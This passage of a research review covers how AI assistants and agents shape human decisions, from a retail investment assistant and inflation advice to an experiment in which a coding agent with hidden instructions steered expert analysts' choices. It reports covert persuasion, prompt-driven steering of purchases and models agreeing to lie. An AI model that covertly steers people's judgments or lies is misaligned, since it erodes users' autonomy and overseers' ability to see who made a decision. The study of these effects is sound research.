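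*U* = *M*(*a*, *v*, *n*, *s*) + *W*(*a*, *v*),

where *W* is the value of the money she ends up with and *M* is how she feels about the morality of what she did. The stakes are *v*, the social norms are *n*, and *s* is how closely other people are watching. In a laboratory, researchers record every choice and the sums are small, so *M* counts for more than it usually would.

Their best-known evidence came from List's experiments with sports card dealers. When the dealers knew they were in an experiment, they gave better cards to buyers who offered more money. In ordinary trading, dealers from out of town, who had little local reputation to protect, did this much less.

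Colin Camerer replied in *The Promise and Success of Lab-Field Generalizability in Experimental Economics* (2011) that most experiments test general principles and are not meant to copy a particular market, and that a result from one market need not hold in another either. Where researchers had deliberately matched a laboratory task to a real setting, the results mostly agreed. Camerer also disputed the strength of the evidence from the card dealers.

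Part of Levitt and List's objection matters less for experiments on AI, because these compare two groups that the researchers watch equally closely. Suppose people give $1.20 in a dictator game but would give only 20 cents if nobody were watching. If chatting with an AI raises gifts by 10% in both settings, it adds 12 cents in the experiment and 2 cents outside it. The effect has the same direction in both settings but is six times as large in the experiment. The direction could also differ if being watched changes how people respond to the chatbot, for example by making them reluctant to refuse its request for a donation.

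Camerer's reply suggests that researchers could make progress by looking for the same kind of decision inside and outside the laboratory. Investment advice is the best candidate so far.

### Investors asking about their own savings

*Generative AI and Retail Investment* (Baldinger, 2026) linked investors' conversations with an AI assistant to their later trades. The assistant runs on ChatGPT and Gemini and became available on the American wealth-management platform Mezzi in November 2024. Baldinger had worked for Mezzi as an unpaid contractor. The data include about 70,000 question-and-answer pairs and all the accounts that investors had linked to the platform, according to *Your Portfolio on AI* (Gupta, 2026), a summary by Baldinger's supervisor.

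The investors decided for themselves whether and when to use the assistant, so comparing users with non-users would be misleading. Baldinger instead used a staggered difference-in-differences design, which takes advantage of people starting at different times. Suppose Ann starts in March and Beth in September. Between February and April, the share of Ann's new purchases that goes into index funds rises from 33% to 43%, while Beth's rises from 33% to 35%. Beth hasn't started yet, so her 2 points show how investors' behaviour was changing anyway. The estimated effect on Ann is

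(43 − 33) − (35 − 33) = 8 percentage points.

Averaging many such comparisons, Baldinger found that using the assistant raised investment in index funds relative to individual stocks by 7.6 percentage points, which Gupta puts at about 23% of the earlier level. The change appeared in the month people started using the assistant and was still there nine months later.

Index funds spread money over many companies, so the investors' portfolios depended less on a few of them. Baldinger measured the benefit as a fall in return loss, the expected return an investor gives up by being poorly diversified at a given level of risk. Return loss fell by 43 basis points on average, or $430 a year on a $100,000 portfolio, and by 101 basis points, or $1,010, for the least diversified portfolios. These are expected gains, and actual returns could be higher or lower.

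The design assumes that Ann would have changed as Beth did if she had not started using AI. Gupta supports this by reporting that early and late starters showed no difference in trend beforehand. That rules out a gradual drift towards index funds but not a sudden change of plan. Someone who inherits money or reads a book about investing may start using the assistant and buying index funds in the same month, and the estimate would wrongly include those purchases in the AI's effect.

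A change to the assistant's system prompt provides better evidence. In December 2025, the platform told the assistant to recommend specific investments more often, and in January it withdrew the instruction. Explicit recommendations to buy rose from 18% of answers to 33%, then fell to 6%. The share of purchases going into funds rose by 8 percentage points while the instruction was in force and fell by 8 points when it ended. Investors had not chosen the timing, so their reasons for adopting AI can't explain the rise and fall. Year-end bonuses or tax planning might explain it, unless investors without the assistant showed no similar pattern.

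Gupta also reports that investors acted within ten trading days on 36% of the answers that recommended buying. Some of them would have bought the same fund anyway, so this figure overstates the assistant's influence.

Investors moved away from their existing habits, although Baldinger had considered that a sycophantic assistant might simply affirm them. Those with the least diversified portfolios improved most. This fits Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that an ordinary chatbot brings people's choices closer together, but here people's own savings were at stake. It is also compatible with an experiment by Greubel and colleagues, in which a chatbot could steer people to a better or a worse fund. The assistant mostly recommended cheap, diversified funds, but the December episode suggests that a company can shift its customers' purchases by rewriting a few lines of text.

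The advice seems to have worked partly because it was personal. People were more likely to follow answers that referred to their actual holdings, although Baldinger did not randomize which answers did so. If personal detail does make advice more persuasive, experiments with an assigned problem will understate the influence of a chatbot that has access to its user's accounts.

Field data can also reveal market-wide effects, which experiments on individuals miss. A single American stock fund received 54% of the assistant's recommendations, and Gupta worries about what happens when millions of people get the same advice. Xiaoxue He (2026), in *When ChatGPT Stops Talking*, uses ChatGPT outages to study whether AI leads small investors to trade alike. An outage interrupts everyone's access at a time no investor chose, so this method also avoids self-selection.

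Advice can only have such effects if people follow it. *AI Financial Advice* asked a representative sample to write requests for financial advice, gave them to GPT-5.2 and simulated the effects of following its advice over a lifetime. In the simulation, people held more diversified funds, kept larger savings buffers and reduced their share of stocks as they aged. Men and women received different recommendations on stocks, and about two-thirds of the difference came from how they wrote their requests. The simulation measures the quality of the advice, and Baldinger's data show how much of similar advice people take.

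### Household budgets and personal problems

Researchers can also randomize access to AI and follow the decisions people make with their own money. *What Would Jeeves Do?* (Gorodnichenko and Heil, 2026) did this with about 4,000 Americans recruited through Prolific in July 2026. One group learned the recent inflation rate, another talked to an AI assistant for up to five minutes about inflation and their finances, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

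With these four groups, the researchers could test whether AI changes how people act on their beliefs. Suppose that learning about inflation makes people expect prices to rise one percentage point faster, whether or not they use AI. Those without AI might plan to spend 1% more now, before prices go up, while the AI's advice might lead the others to plan to spend 1% less.

Most people asked about their household budgets, and the AI generally told them to cut back. Gorodnichenko and Heil found that this advice changed how people's expectations translated into planned and actual spending. But the conversation barely affected their uncertainty, their explanations of inflation or their understanding of economic concepts, so a study that measured only beliefs would have missed most of the effect.

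Participants had their own money at stake, so the researchers did not have to pay for each decision. This is a big advantage over a $3 task, although the participants still came from an online panel and had the conversation because it was part of a survey.

Luettgau and colleagues (2025) studied more personal decisions in *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being*. British adults talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships. Two to three weeks later, about three-quarters said they had followed its advice, but their well-being was no better than a control group's.

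The comparison of well-being uses random assignment, but the figure for following advice is self-reported. Some advice also takes little effort to follow, such as going to bed earlier, and some repeats what the person already meant to do. Still, the finding makes it unlikely that people treat a chat about their own lives as mere entertainment. Researchers need to measure outcomes as well as compliance, because people may follow advice that does nothing for them.

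### Fifty analysts and an agent with an assigned side

An agent is an AI system that carries out work in many steps, for instance by writing and running code. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, Anthropic, October 2026) tested how much an agent influences the experts who use it. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) presents the study as a test of the common assumption that experts still make the important decisions when they hand the rest of their work to an agent.

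Fifty people experienced in causal inference, the statistical study of cause and effect, spent about an hour analysing data with Claude Code, a coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.8. Their client was a fictional farming cooperative that had offered its members an advisory programme. They had to estimate how much the programme raised farms' productivity and recommend whether to expand or close it.

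The task contained five decisions with two defensible options each, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists:

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| Method of comparison | Difference-in-differences | Adjusting for differences in levels |
| Farms to assess | Those that enrolled | The whole membership |
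| Weighting | Every farm counts equally | Larger producers count more |
| Recommendation | Expand the programme | Close it |

For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip set which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly for that option, leave the data intact and switch sides if the data clearly supported the other option, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026). The analysts didn't know about the coin flips, and none guessed.

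On the first four decisions, participants chose the agent's side 86% of the time. They would have done so about half the time if the agent had no influence. So about 86% chose a given option when the agent favoured it, compared with 14% when the agent favoured the alternative, a gap of 72 percentage points.

Each of those choices could move the estimated productivity gain by several points, and the cooperative's board wanted to expand the programme only if the gain was about 3% to 4% (凤凰网, *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制*, 2026). One defensible set of choices might therefore yield an estimate of 2% and another 6%.

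The agent's assigned side on the final recommendation had a smaller effect, 17 points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.069). But its sides on the four earlier decisions were enough to predict 82% of the recommendations to expand or close, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. This analysis was exploratory, and 50 people is a small sample for such a comparison, but it suggests a way that AI could determine a conclusion without arguing for it.

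Many analysts had no opinion for the agent to change. In 77% of decisions, the agent stated its side before the analyst had taken one, and in 39% the analyst neither took a position nor asked about the alternatives. Among analysts who had already taken a side, 60% switched when the agent disagreed, 53 points more than when it agreed.

In Conlon and Schwardmann's design, all participants state a leaning before the chat. People who have committed themselves to a leaning may be harder to persuade than people who go to a chatbot with an open mind. Researchers could test this by asking only half the participants for their leaning, though they could then measure polarization only in that half.

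Afterwards, the analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they had to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, some almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. The rest may still have been aware of its influence, since an analyst who has to justify measuring yield per hectare will normally give a reason for the measure rather than say that Claude suggested it. But someone reviewing her written justification couldn't tell that a coin flip had decided the choice.

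Both options were defensible, so the experiment does not show that the agent made the analyses worse. An analyst lost little by accepting the agent's suggestion, and paying her for accuracy could not have helped her choose. No real farm depended on the recommendation, and an analyst who expected to defend her method before a board might have examined it more closely.

The participants were also well qualified in statistics but new to farming, and almost a third had worked in data analysis for two years or less. Herdagdelen and colleagues registered their plan only after the first 17 participants had started, but the 72-point effect is too large for flexible analysis to explain much of it.

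Ordinary agents still favor some options, even though no coin flip assigns them a side. Without an assigned side, the agent picked the same five options in 91% of runs. If many analysts rely on the same model, their separate studies could agree because of the model rather than the evidence.

### Eight weeks instead of five minutes

A longer study can find a larger or smaller effect than a short one. In the study by Kirk and colleagues, a month of daily chats increased people's desire for AI companionship, but a single session did not. In Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla's eight-week experiment on covert persuasion, a chatbot argued its case whenever a particular economic policy came up, and moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. A single conversation with an openly persuasive chatbot moved opinion by 21 points.

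The open and covert chatbots differed in how much they argued as well as in how openly they did it, so the results don't show that people resist hidden persuasion better than open persuasion. The open conversation was entirely about the policy, while the covert chatbot had to wait for a chance to bring it up, and most people use a chatbot for other things. A fair test of secrecy would give both groups equally long discussions of the policy and tell only one group what the chatbot was trying to do.

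The smaller figure is more informative about everyday use, though. Laboratory chats focus on one subject, so they show what a model can do when it has someone's full attention. The effect of an openly persuasive chat may also fade, as most of the opinion change in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments did. An average shift of 1 point could still matter in a close vote, but a developer who multiplied the 21-point effect by its number of users would greatly overestimate its model's influence.

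### When the models change

Conlon and Schwardmann ran their experiment in March 2026 with GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, which newer models have since replaced. They expect the depolarizing effect of AI advice to be stable across time, markets and kinds of decision, because models were not clearly becoming more sycophantic and users did not want them to be.

That argument covers only sycophancy. A newer model might be no more sycophantic but better informed, which could strengthen depolarization but could also make a one-sided case more convincing. Gupta notes that newer models handle long documents better, which lets them use more of an investor's portfolio data in their advice. Agents that carry out a whole analysis can also influence people in ways a three-minute chat cannot, because they decide what to compute and what to leave out.

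Exact effect sizes will therefore go out of date quickly. The −0.216 SD in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the AI's lead over professional canvassers and the rates at which particular models agreed to lie about dice all come from tests of products from a particular period.

Findings that depend mainly on people should last longer, especially if they have already appeared with different models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 mini and Step 3.5 Flash came from three companies and differed in ability. People who received wrong answers or bad recommendations from any of them still chose worse than people without AI. A better model will give wrong advice less often, but there is little reason to expect people to get better at spotting it, and they may get worse if good experiences make them less careful.

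How a chatbot sounds is only weakly connected to how it affects people's choices, and this should also hold for newer models. The weak connection has appeared in decisions about money, a logic puzzle and political persuasion, and it reflects how readers respond to arguments. The share of opposing arguments a chatbot must raise to keep choices from polarizing is much less certain to stay the same, because it depends on how good those arguments are.

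### What a release decision could use

A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know whether it affects people differently from the one it replaces. The developer can't learn this from old results, but can rerun the old experiments with both models. The experiments also need a group without AI. Testing both models at the same time, with the same tasks and the same kind of participants, keeps changes in the panel or in public familiarity with AI from being mistaken for differences between the models.

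The choice between two funds that Greubel and colleagues used would suit tests of newer models because it has a clear wrong answer. About 66% of investors chose the worse fund when the neutral chatbot promoted it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 71% with a new model, a developer would need about 1,400 investors for each model. The developer should set the sample size and the largest acceptable increase before seeing any results.

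Testing a model with instructions to mislead people measures how much damage someone could do with it. The developer also needs to test the model with its normal instructions to see how it affects people who ask it for help. If the effect is large with instructions to mislead but small with the normal ones, restricting who can rewrite the system prompt may be more useful than delaying the release.

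Small paid tasks can't measure effects that take months or depend on someone's own circumstances, so some of the evidence has to be collected after an AI system is released. Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Firm Productivity*, show that companies can run randomized experiments with millions of users. An online retailer added AI to seven parts of its service in 2023 and 2024 and compared users' sales. The effect ranged from no change to a 16.3% increase, depending on how much the AI improved on what the company already did.

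Higher sales show that the retailer gained, but not whether its customers did. An AI developer could use the same method to measure outcomes closer to users' interests. For example, it could give a new model to a random half of an investment platform's consenting customers, keep the other half on the old model for a few months, and compare the two groups' fees, diversification and borrowing. If customers with the new model did worse on any of these measures, the developer could restore the old one before switching the remaining customers.
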